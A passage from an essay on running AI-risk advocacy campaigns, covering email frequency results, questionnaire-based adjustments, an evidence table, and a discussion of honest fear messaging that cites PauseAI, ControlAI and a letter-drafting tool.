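|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed their MP | 60 | 100 | 110 |
| Unsubscribed by week 12 | 80 | 160 | 400 |

Six messages did better than two, by more than chance would usually produce. The weekly group sent ten extra emails, a difference that could easily be chance. It also lost 240 extra subscribers, which is too many to be chance. Even if the weekly messages did prompt those ten emails, the campaign would have lost 24 subscribers for each one. It should keep to six messages, or try eight next time.

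Counting departures won't explain them. The campaign also sends a short questionnaire to a different random sample of each group in weeks 1, 6 and 12, so that few people have to answer it twice. It asks about boredom, anger, fear and whether writing to an MP would help. It includes people who have unsubscribed, provided they agreed to this at the start. The answers in week 6 arrive early enough to change the second half:

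| Answers in week 6, compared with the two-message group | Likely problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| More boredom, with no more anger or fear | Tedium | Skip week 7 unless the researcher has something new to report. |
| More anger, and more people saying the campaign is pushing them | Reactance | Remove the requests until week 9 and give the critic more space. |
| More fear at first, less belief that writing would help, and fewer people opening the emails | Avoidance | Bring forward the doctor's message about the bill. |

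Most supporters already agree, so the campaign needs a different measure of success for them. It counts how many visited the MP and how many brought someone new. If a supporter says she is bored but still turns up with a friend, the organiser need not worry about wear-out in her case.

A final survey of all three groups in week 24 would show whether the weekly group was still irritated and whether anyone was still concerned.

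The evidence for these choices varies a great deal:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Offer a remedy with a frightening message | Fairly strong evidence from health experiments, and weaker evidence for political action |
| Leave gaps between messages | Good evidence that gaps help, but the two-week gap is a guess |
| Send newcomers six messages | Mostly judgement, since no experiment has tested AI warnings at this pace |
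| Change the story each time | Some evidence from persuasion experiments |
| Change the speaker each time | Judgement |
| Begin with jobs and children | Evidence that people find these messages compelling, but little that they act on them |
| Send supporters fewer warnings | Judgement, and the American climate experiment gives a reason to doubt it, because supporters there did not tire |
| Ask supporters to bring a friend | Observational evidence from other movements |
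| Mention extinction in the first email | An ethical judgement, with an unknown cost in lost readers |

The campaign could measure that last drawback without deceiving anyone by putting the sentence about extinction at the top of the first email for half the newcomers and at the bottom for the rest.

### How frightening can an honest warning be?

A campaigner has to choose which true things to stress. She can fairly tell parents about the danger to children, or describe vividly how an AI catastrophe might happen, even if the description frightens people. Her message becomes deceptive when she tries to make people more certain of the catastrophe than she is herself.

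Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She could show her leaflet to 200 strangers and ask what chance they think its author would give. If they typically guess 10% or 15%, the leaflet is honest enough. If they guess 60%, she should rewrite it, even if every sentence is true and the honest version would bring in fewer letters.

A campaigner who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction has good reasons not to exaggerate that figure, even if exaggeration could seem justified with everyone's life at stake. People may shrug at 10%, although it would justify drastic action, and a leaflet that makes them believe 60% might get them to respond about as strongly as they should. But her estimate may be too high, and people who don't know it can't help to correct it. The lie would also weaken honest warnings, because once the public suspects that campaigners double their figures,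 people will hear an honest 10% as 5%. Warnings about AI may have to continue for decades, and a campaigner who gives interviews will sooner or later say what she really thinks.

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells campaigners to stress uncertainty and never to say that AI will take over. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* makes a headline claim that is harder to defend, telling visitors that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 extinction statement called for making AI risk a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not say that the risks are equally large.

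Campaigners can exaggerate hope as well as fear. ControlAI says on the same page that more than 125 British legislators support its campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". If emails directly persuaded five to ten of these legislators, emails account for 4% to 8% of the signatures. ControlAI's sentence is true, but many readers will imagine a larger share. A supporter who believes this, writes six times and gets no reply may conclude that nothing works.

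Fear can also harm listeners, which a count of letters doesn't measure. The biomedicine graduate who had repeated bouts of severe anxiety was already convinced, so more frightening messages would have done harm for no gain. PauseAI advises its campaigners to make people feel responsible, on the grounds that "there are no adults in the room". That is a heavy burden for someone with little power over the outcome. A limited request, such as one visit to one MP, gives an anxious person a task they can finish.

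Soares thinks that talking about jobs first usually hides a campaigner's real motive, and that people notice. A campaigner who regards job losses as a side issue will tend to argue about them oddly, and her listeners will decide that she is either confused or hiding something. García Martínez similarly warns against changing the message to please different parties, because they will find out.

The objection is weaker against a campaigner who sincerely worries about both. PauseAI also signals a further concern in its slogan, "AI is not just coming for your job". But sincere concern about jobs does not determine what a campaign will do when its aims conflict. A supermarket cashier might join because of self-service tills, only for the campaign to back a treaty two years later that bans superintelligence but leaves supermarkets free to automate. She would have good reason to think the campaign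 had used her if she learned only when the treaty was announced that extinction was its main concern. If the campaign had told her so in its first email, she might be disappointed but would have no grounds to feel cheated.

A lobbyist can mislead legislators in the same way by presenting 500 people's letters about their jobs as support for preventing extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, a tool that drafts letters for supporters, partly avoids this by asking which issues matter most to them and basing the letter on their answers. The letters may be less united than a campaign would like, but an MP who rang one of the senders would hear the same concern as in the letter.
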